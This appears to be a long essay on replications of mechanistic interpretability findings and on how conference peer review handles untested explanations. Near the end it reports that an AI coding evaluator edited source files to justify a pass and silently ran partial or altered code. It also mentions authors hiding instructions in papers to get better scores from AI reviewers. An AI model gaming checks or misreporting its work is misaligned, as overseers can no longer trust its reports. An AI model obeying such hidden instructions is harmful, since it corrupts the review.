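Later tests supported step 2 less well. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could not do the multiplication in step 2. They called the original algorithm the Clock and proposed that the second network uses a different one, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle and checks which slice of the disc the average falls in.

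The Pizza method can be tested because a network that uses it should be less confident when its two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre of the disc, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for nearly opposite inputs.

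When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A paper that tested only the Clock formula could have reported that it explained three quarters of the variance, even though this evidence suggests the network was using a different algorithm.

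Two years later, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that there were two algorithms. They downloaded a trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' published files and studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. Adding the two points, as the Pizza does, produces this disc. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

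McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that all the earlier accounts describe versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In their account, each neuron narrows the answer down to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the network picks the number on which the neurons agree. The same two researchers led both papers, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

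The modular-addition result is probably the best-replicated explanation in mechanistic interpretability, and the replications support part of it. Several groups have found the circles and the small number of frequencies in different kinds of network. Researchers still disagree about how the network combines its two inputs, so the original abstract's claim to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" now looks too strong.

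### Two accounts of the same network

Researchers then asked whether the idea extends beyond addition. A permutation reorders a list, and a list of five items has 120 permutations. Doing one permutation after another has the same effect as a single permutation. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine this way a group, and modular addition is a simpler example.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer to combine two permutations. They proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that best matches the product. The addition algorithm is a special case of this method. As evidence, they reported that two patterns predicted by their account explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. They also found the matrices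 in the network's weights and activations, and showed that removing the relevant parts destroyed the network's performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a permutation is odd or even. Instead, they observed neurons sorting permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put a certain item in a certain place. A typical neuron adds one number for each input, and the two numbers cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's set. The network can work out the whole answer from 25 such sets, one for each combination of item and place.

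They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. For example, a network that counts shared cosets also produces output scores that correlate with the predicted patterns. They then ran causal tests on 128 trained networks, including these:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the internal codes for the first and second inputs | 1% |
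| Flip the sign of the first input's contribution | 0% |
| Flip both signs | 100% |
| Stop the neurons from discarding negative values | 100% |

If the two contributions have to cancel, flipping the sign of one should ruin the answer, and flipping both should do no harm. These were risky predictions, and they held. Flipping both signs even made the networks more confident in the right answers, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

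However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to distinguish it from rival explanations.

Wu and colleagues used a different kind of test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should allow someone to guarantee the network's accuracy with less work than trying every input. Their procedure has four steps:

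1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much its score for the right answer beats its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must get these right.

In an invented example, the idealised network gives the right answer a 10-point lead. If the real network can differ from it by at most 4 points, the real network's answer is guaranteed to be right. If it can differ by 12, its answer may well be right, but the explanation doesn't guarantee it.

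For the coset account, this procedure could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues then proposed a fuller account, in which the matrices shuffle a small set of learned vectors. With this account, the procedure guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of their 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks turned out to deviate from the account in specific ways, so the procedure had found real gaps in the new account too.

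Each of the earlier papers gave part of the explanation. In every network that Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons showed both the link to matrices that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the sorting into cosets that Stander and colleagues reported. But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and Stander and colleagues had not determined exactly how the neurons work together. The combined account also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues' paper. Networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, apparently because a full circuit needs only 25 neurons for the first kind but 100 for the second.

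Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against the coset account. Someone has to translate a loosely worded explanation into a precise program, and a better translation might have given a better guarantee. Wu and colleagues also claim to understand only about half of their networks. Seven months later, McCracken and colleagues still gave a simpler version of the story, describing the coset paper as "refuting" the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal without mentioning that a third paper had found both accounts partly right.

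### Rerunning thirty projects

These disputes took years. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried a faster method in *The Story is Not the Science*, using an evaluator built from an AI coding agent. It reads a mechanistic interpretability project, runs its code, attempts to reproduce the results, and checks whether the findings extend to a new model or new data.

One evaluation covered 30 research outputs. In ten, AI agents tried to replicate known results, including the modular-addition algorithm. In another ten, AI agents investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that did not match the results.

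Two thirds of the outputs came from AI agents, so these figures are not a failure rate for published papers. But if more than 90% of the 30 outputs failed on reproducibility, at most two passed, so at least eight of the ten human projects must have failed. By the same reasoning, at least four of the ten had a coherence failure. Ten projects is a small sample, however, and Bai and colleagues chose them.

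It was also easy for a project to fail. The reproducibility checks covered whether the code ran, whether it gave the same results, and whether any of it was redundant. The evaluator examined each project three times, and a failure in any run counted. If a sound project had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a check in each run, and the runs were independent, it would fail that check 27% of the time.

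The individual failures ranged from trivial to serious:

- In one human project, a notebook would not open because its file was missing closing brackets.
- Another human project lacked the code for some of the experiments described in its paper.
- An AI agent had calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave 0.72 instead of 0.66.
- Another agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a known circuit, although the circuit had recovered −4.2% of the model's performance.

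Only the last of these is direct evidence against an explanation. A broken notebook prevents others from checking a claim, but the claim may still be true. Code can also run and reproduce a number that doesn't support the conclusion, as with a probe on a random network.

Human judges used the same checklists and found 87 problems. The evaluator found 67 of these and reported 51 more. If every reported problem was real, there were 138, of which the human judges found 63% and the evaluator 86%. Each project had only one human judge, who was also one of the paper's authors. These judges rated the evaluator's work above 4.7 out of 5, but ratings from outsiders would be more convincing.

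The evaluator agreed with the judges more than 80% of the time when it could run code. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for two restricted versions, one that was given only the written report and one that could read the code but not run it. Both tended to fail projects too often. This is fairly good evidence that running the code matters, at least for checklists that are largely about code.

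### Organised replication

Most retests happen because one researcher becomes curious or suspicious, but a few groups now do them more systematically. Lan and colleagues point to Second Look Research, which aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work. During a summer fellowship, the group replicated several influential safety papers and reran some of the experiments on newer models. It reports, for example, that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for models such as GPT-5.5. It also ran into code that was incomplete or never made public, and settings that differed from those in the paper.

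A related proposal, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, argues for a dedicated team. Researchers seem to agree that some AI safety work is low-quality, false or misleading, but nobody has systematically checked the field's empirical papers.

Lindsey reported that Claude models can sometimes notice and name a concept that a researcher has inserted into their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a blog post, describes a search for the same ability in Meta's model. Its author tried different insertion strengths and layers and found no case that met Lindsey's strict definition. The post cites another replication, by Lederman and Mahowald, in which large open models could detect that something was wrong but not identify what. These results suggest that the ability doesn't extend to every large model, but they don't show that the original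 finding about Claude was mistaken.

Newer models may also have been trained on the paper, and a model that recognises a published test scenario may behave differently for that reason alone.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The cases above don't establish that most explanations fail when someone else tests them, because critics don't pick their targets at random. They tend to choose famous claims, which are worth the effort, or doubtful ones, which are likely to yield a result. Critics also have less to publish when they find that the original claim was right.

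This selection can greatly raise the failure rate among retests. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 published explanations are wrong, and critics retest 20% of the wrong ones but only 2% of the right ones. They would retest 20 wrong explanations and 18 right ones. More than half of the retests would fail, although only 10% of the published explanations were wrong.

The choice of tasks can also make the field look better than it is. Researchers have often returned to modular addition, partly because it is a small task with a known mathematical structure. Stander and colleagues point out that they had the full set of possible inputs and a small network, and still found the work difficult. Success on such tasks is weak evidence of how often explanations of large language models are right.

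Most papers are never retested, so it is unknown whether their explanations would pass. Counting these explanations as correct would be as much of a mistake as assuming that they fail as often as the famous ones.

Choosing which papers to retest at random would remove the bias in selecting them. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology studies, draws recent papers at random from top journals so that its results reflect the current state of the field. Its first report covered a dozen attempts, too few for a precise rate. If interpretability researchers retested 30 randomly chosen papers and nine failed, the estimated failure rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%. With 100 papers and 30 failures, the interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%.

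The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. The group-operations dispute shows how hard that can be, because both accounts turned out to be partly right. They would also need a rule for papers that nobody can retest. If 40 of the 100 papers lacked usable code or data and 10 of the other 60 failed, the true failure rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Leaving out the 40 would give 17%, but those papers may well be less reliable than the rest.

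Rerunning the code of 100 random papers seems feasible. Bai and colleagues' judges often needed more than three hours to evaluate a human-written project, and their AI evaluator needed about one hour. Testing whether the papers' explanations are true would take far longer. Stander and colleagues say it took "extensive effort" just to understand why their account of one small network differed from the earlier account.

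## How peer review treats untested explanations

Researchers retest few explanations after publication, but nearly every paper in the conference surveys had to pass peer review first. Reviewers could have asked for a test of an explanation or a weaker claim about it. Whether they did depends partly on the venues' instructions to reviewers.

### What the rules require

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published instructions for their 2026 reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language processing conferences, has longer instructions that it updates over time. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions year-round, states its standard in its *Acceptance Criteria*.

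| Venue | What reviewers check | A rule that affects missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Whether theory or experiments support the claims well | Theory papers need no experiments |
| ICML | Whether the experiments actually test the hypotheses | A paper with limited evaluation can still get a "weak accept" |
| ICLR | Whether the paper supports its claims | Reviewers may ask for extra experiments of limited scope |
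| ACL Rolling Review | Whether claims go beyond the sample or the evidence | A missing experiment is a weakness only if the claim depends on it |
| TMLR | Whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims | Authors may run more tests or reduce the claim |

All five have a general rule against claims that go beyond the evidence, but none requires a causal test, a randomised-network control or a user study for an explanation.

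In principle, the general rule is enough to stop most of the overstatements described earlier. ACL Rolling Review gives the example of concluding from benchmark scores that language models "understand" language. A reviewer could object in the same way to concluding from a probe's accuracy that a network "computes" something. ACL reviewers should also ask whether authors have checked the reliability of any language model they use as a judge, which matters for papers that have a model write and score descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Under NeurIPS's paper information checklist, which authors complete, claims should also reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise.

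There is good reason not to name particular tests. Requiring a user study would be pointless for a paper about what an attention head does, as would requiring an ablation for a paper that claims only that some information is decodable. But without named tests, a reviewer has to work out which test the claim needs and explain why.

Under ACL Rolling Review's rule about extra experiments, much can depend on whether a reviewer explains why an experiment is needed. For example, a randomised-network control is optional if a paper claims that sentiment is decodable from a network's activations, but necessary if it claims that the network *learned* to represent sentiment. If the reviewer writes only "please add a random baseline", the area chair, who oversees the reviews, can't tell which case applies and may well treat the request as a suggestion.

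### The argument against review

Bai and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both blame the reviewing system for some of the weak evidence in mechanistic interpretability. Together with complaints from the conferences themselves, their points add up to this argument:

1. Reviewers judge the written account and rarely run the code.
2. They reward new methods more than tests of existing ones.
3. They have no shared standard for which test a claim needs.
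4. They have too many papers to examine each one closely.
5. So reviewers let through explanations that nobody has tested.

### Reading without running

Bai and colleagues say that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run code, even when authors share it. They give no figure for how often reviewers run it, but the review rules make it plausible that they rarely do. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that they don't have to run anything, and neither it nor ICLR requires them to read supplementary material.

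Under ACL Rolling Review's newest rules, someone who volunteers to review on behalf of two submissions may have to write up to ten reviews. Rerunning and evaluating ten projects at the pace of Bai and colleagues' human judges could take that reviewer more than 30 hours.

Reviewers can notice a missing test without running the code. The text normally shows whether a paper on probes has a randomised-network control, or whether any doctors took part in a study of a method meant to help them. Running the code catches other problems, such as a score calculated from only the first 20 examples. Not running code is therefore a better explanation for wrong results passing review than for untested claims passing. Reviewers who skip an appendix that contains a good test will judge the paper too harshly.

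### New methods and negative results

About 77% of the recent conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed presented a new method as their main contribution. One reason, according to Lan and colleagues, is that checking small parts of other people's papers brings researchers little prestige and does little for their careers. ACL Rolling Review's advice to reviewers also suggests that they undervalue such work. ACL Rolling Review lists dismissing a paper because its results are negative or unsurprising as a common mistake, and reminds reviewers that reproductions deserve fair consideration.

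However, NeurIPS and ICML both state in their official rules that new insight from evaluating existing methods is as valuable as a new method. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* encourages in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods, and TMLR doesn't require novelty at all. The 77% figure can't show whether reviewers follow these rules, because authors may submit far more papers about new methods.

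In 2026 NeurIPS let authors label a paper "Negative Results", but it set a high bar for both significance and originality. The result must contradict something widely believed and matter to a good number of people. An experiment that didn't turn out as hoped doesn't qualify without deeper analysis. The finding that some saliency maps stay much the same when a network's weights are randomised would probably have met this standard in 2018, but a careful demonstration that a little-known circuit doesn't do what its discoverers said probably wouldn't. The rule is a sensible way to select interesting papers, but it reinforces critics' tendency to retest only famous claims.

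### Which test should a reviewer ask for?

Lan and colleagues think it is still unclear what counts as good experimental practice in mechanistic interpretability. They give examples of what an auditor might look for:

| Common fault | Evidence that the authors avoided it |
|---|---|
| A plausible explanation that fails on wider data | Tests on altered inputs and on data held back from the analysis |
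| Hand-picked examples | Results on random or complete data, including failures |
| No sanity check | The same method run on random models or scrambled labels |
| Correlations only | Ablation, patching, or tests of necessity and sufficiency |

One objection to the argument is that none of the advice in the table is new or obscure. A reviewer who works on interpretability will know most of it and can already use the general rules to insist on it. ACL Rolling Review even lets reviewers reject appeals to precedent, such as defending a weak test just by citing earlier papers that used it.

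The lack of a standard probably matters most for reviewers from outside the field. Lan and colleagues hope that written guidelines would especially help these reviewers. But even with a codebook, Lin and Liu's coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, and reviewers without one would presumably disagree more.

### More papers, not enough reviewers

Bai and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. That is a 15-fold increase, or about 25% a year. ICLR received 19,809 submissions for 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

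Large numbers of submissions are a problem only if there are too few reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* gives figures for both.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

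Assuming three reviews per paper, the average load rose from about 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per person in four months. Some of the increase is seasonal, because authors prefer certain deadlines. In response, ACL Rolling Review lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave authors with several submissions more papers to review. It conceded that these changes might make the reviews worse.

Reviewers are likely to neglect checking evidence. ICML warns them that finding out whether a paper has substantiated its claims is often the most time-consuming part of the job. ICLR's organisers say in their account of the conference's 2027 submission policies that verifying a paper's correctness can take a huge amount of work. They also blame AI tools for letting people produce something that looks like a paper without being able to verify its claims. They mention a post in which the chairs of COLM, a conference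 on language modelling, coined or adopted the word "slopterpretability". ICML also complains about authors who use such tools to submit many small variations on one theme.

Conference chairs dispute that standards have collapsed. ICLR (2026) reported that its programme met the conference's established standards because area chairs took on an unusually large workload. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track had fewer accepted papers than the venue could hold, so the chairs were not taking weak papers to fill space. Both are organisers' judgements of their own work, and neither addresses explanations.

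Nauta and colleagues found that the share of explainability papers with only anecdotal evidence fell between 2016 and 2020, while submissions were rising. If reviewer overload were the main reason explanations go untested, that share should have grown. Overload may still have slowed the improvement, and the steepest recent increases in submissions came after the survey ended.

### Nobody has measured the effect of review

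Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from the counts in published papers. The counts leave out the papers that reviewers rejected. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a claimed faithfulness test in 56% of conference papers. Suppose a conference accepts 27% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2026. The same 56% could then arise in very different ways:

| Submissions that claim a faithfulness test | Acceptance rate with a test | Acceptance rate without one |
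|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 17% |
| 56% | 27% | 27% |
| 70% | 22% | 40% |

In the top row, reviewers strongly favour papers that include a test, and the share of published papers with one would be much lower without peer review. In the middle row, reviewers have no preference, and in the bottom row, they lower that share. The published share alone isn't enough to tell which row is closest to the truth.

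Reviewers can also improve a paper before acceptance. ICLR lets authors revise their submissions during the discussion period and tells reviewers that any experiments they request should mainly validate existing results more thoroughly. TMLR reviewers list the changes they want and mark which are critical for acceptance. If a reviewer asks for a randomised-network control and the authors add it, a later survey will count the paper as tested, with no sign that the reviewer prompted the test.

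No published study seems to have counted how often reviewers ask for tests of explanations, or how often authors then run them. The claim that peer review lets untested explanations through is therefore an inference from reviewing rules and reviewers' workload.

The material for such a study exists. OpenReview, the website that runs reviewing for many of these conferences, hosts ICLR's reviews, and ICLR makes even rejected papers public. ICML publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, which could bias a sample. Researchers could proceed as follows:

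1. Draw a random sample of ICLR submissions that make interpretability claims, including rejected and withdrawn ones.
2. Record which claims the first version tests.
3. Record every request for a causal test, control or user study in the reviews.
4. Record which of those tests the final version contains.
5. Compare acceptance rates for papers with and without tests, allowing for other differences in quality.

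In a hypothetical example, 80 of 200 initial submissions lack a needed test. Reviewers ask for the test for 30 of them, and the authors supply it for 20. Review would have fixed a quarter of the untested papers and missed the problem in 50. ICLR's 2026 round would be an awkward choice for the study because the chairs changed how area chairs wrote their final assessments partway through the round, and someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview's software the same year.

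Even this study would miss any ablations that authors run before submitting because they expect reviewers to demand them, since the reviews would then contain no request. An experiment could measure this effect, for instance if a conference announced in advance that a random half of its reviewing areas would require authors to state how they tested their explanations.

### Asking authors to state more

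Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar venues to add their disclosure protocol to existing submission checklists. Authors would have to label causal claims and name the strategy that supports each one. They would also have to number the assumptions behind those claims, give readers a way to judge each core assumption, and discuss how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

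Lin and Liu apply this protocol to Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing "John and Mary went to the store". The abstract would present the circuit as a causal claim based on patching, and the main text would list the usual assumptions of patching, including that the circuit contains every pathway for the task. Wang and colleagues had seen backup components take over when they ablated others. The protocol would have put that observation next to the assumption it calls into question, where a reviewer would almost certainly notice it.

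Reviewers can apply the protocol quickly, since they can see at once whether the list is there, but authors can avoid it by describing their findings without causal words. This would often be an improvement, because the claim would then fit the evidence, but readers may still interpret "circuit" as a causal term. Experience with Mendelian randomisation is also discouraging, since many authors in that field omit assumptions that reporting guidelines require them to state.

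Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a five-point checklist for explainability research in general, so it would also cover papers that make no claim about a network's internal mechanism. Their survey indicates that a checklist could get more papers to define their terms but couldn't ensure that their tests are good. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability, and a reviewer can check for a definition in a minute. But more than half of authors could already tick a box that asked whether they had tested faithfulness, including those whose test was poor. Lan and colleagues warn that guidelines can create this false sense of rigour, and want them to be only one consideration among several.

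### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues want reviewing to extend beyond the decision to publish. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of individual figures, most of which are too small for a paper. Users would also debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence came in. The platform would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if someone refuted one of them.

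Their best example again concerns Wang and colleagues' circuit. A researcher re-examined it with causal scrubbing, a demanding test that swaps activations the explanation treats as interchangeable. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. This result appeared in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where readers of the conference paper would be unlikely to find it.

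The platform depends on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. They hope that public portfolios of reviews will earn people credit, much as programmers gain a reputation from code they share. That might work, but only if employers value the portfolios. Commenters would also tend to choose famous papers, as other critics do, and leave most explanations unexamined. Open voting also risks spam and popularity contests, which Lan and colleagues propose to limit by letting readers filter for verified experts.

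### Letting AI run the code

Bai and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators run the code while human reviewers judge novelty, framing and scope. This would help with reviewers' lack of time, since their AI evaluator was faster than the human judges. It also found problems the judges had missed.

But the evaluator sometimes ignored its instructions. In early runs it edited a project's source files to justify a pass, though it had been told not to. When told to rerun code exactly, it occasionally ran only some functions or altered its copy without saying so. Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by making the prompts stricter and restricting access to files, and newer coding agents may make fewer such mistakes. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers to get better scores from AI reviewers, which ICML now forbids.

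A more basic limitation is that code can run perfectly and still not test the explanation. An evaluator could be much more useful if it also ran the missing control, for example by repeating a probing experiment on a model with random weights, because it would then test the claim as well as the arithmetic. Someone would still have to decide which control fits the claim. The conference would also need to run the evaluator itself to protect confidentiality, since ACL Rolling Review bars reviewers from giving submissions to outside services that may keep the data.

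### A place for refutations

Conferences could also create a track for papers that test published explanations. This would reward people for doing such tests, and reviewers would not compare a replication with a new method. One objection is that a refutation appears after the original paper, often years later. Another is that a track for refutations alone would make the field look worse than it is. If researchers can publish a failed replication more easily than a successful one, they have a reason to look for failures. Accepting well-designed retests before anyone knows the result would remove that incentive.

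### What venues had adopted by late 2026

None of the five venues included Lin and Liu's protocol or a checklist specific to explanations in its reviewing rules. Some existing practices overlap with the proposals.

| Proposal | Closest practice at the five venues |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of identification assumptions | ACL Rolling Review says authors should state all assumptions clearly, in a rule mostly about proofs |
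| Checklist for explainability papers | General checklists that cover all of machine learning |
| Continuous public reviewing | ICLR and TMLR publish reviews and discussions of submissions |
| AI evaluators that run code | An AI tool at ACL Rolling Review that comments on draft reviews |
| A track for refutations | The "Negative Results" label at NeurIPS and a certification for reproductions at TMLR |

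TMLR's certification for papers that mainly reproduce published work comes closest to rewarding retests whatever their outcome. To qualify, a paper must also add something, such as new baselines or ablations. TMLR papers can also win a place at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML through a joint scheme, so a good replication could reach a conference audience. ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* cover a smaller venue, a workshop at ICLR 2026 about where language models need to improve.

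REVAS, the tool at ACL Rolling Review, checks a reviewer's list of weaknesses without access to the paper. In a first trial in March 2026, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. Since May it has also checked for ten of the common reviewing mistakes that ACL Rolling Review lists, including requests for unnecessary extra experiments. This could help authors who face unreasonable demands. It might also discourage reviewers from asking for a control that a claim needs, although they are free to ignore the tool. Counting requests for such controls before and after the tool's introduction would show whether this happens.

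The biggest changes in 2026 concerned the number of papers. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October, guarantees a paper a review only if its authors name a qualified person who will review other papers in return. That person must also vouch that the submission is ready for a leading conference. Other papers enter a lottery for the remaining reviews. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers per cycle, or more than five as first author.

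For 2027, ICLR also limited each author to 20 papers, and to only one paper with no author qualified to review. The limit of 20 will make little difference by itself, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The other limit affects more people, since about a fifth of submissions in 2026 had no author among the reviewers. After initial screening, reviewers accepted these at about half the rate of other papers. But some were excellent, and ICLR admits that the rule may lead senior researchers to lend their names to work they had no part in. It plans to share data on the results. Since its reviews are public, outsiders could also check whether reviewers with fewer papers ask for more tests.
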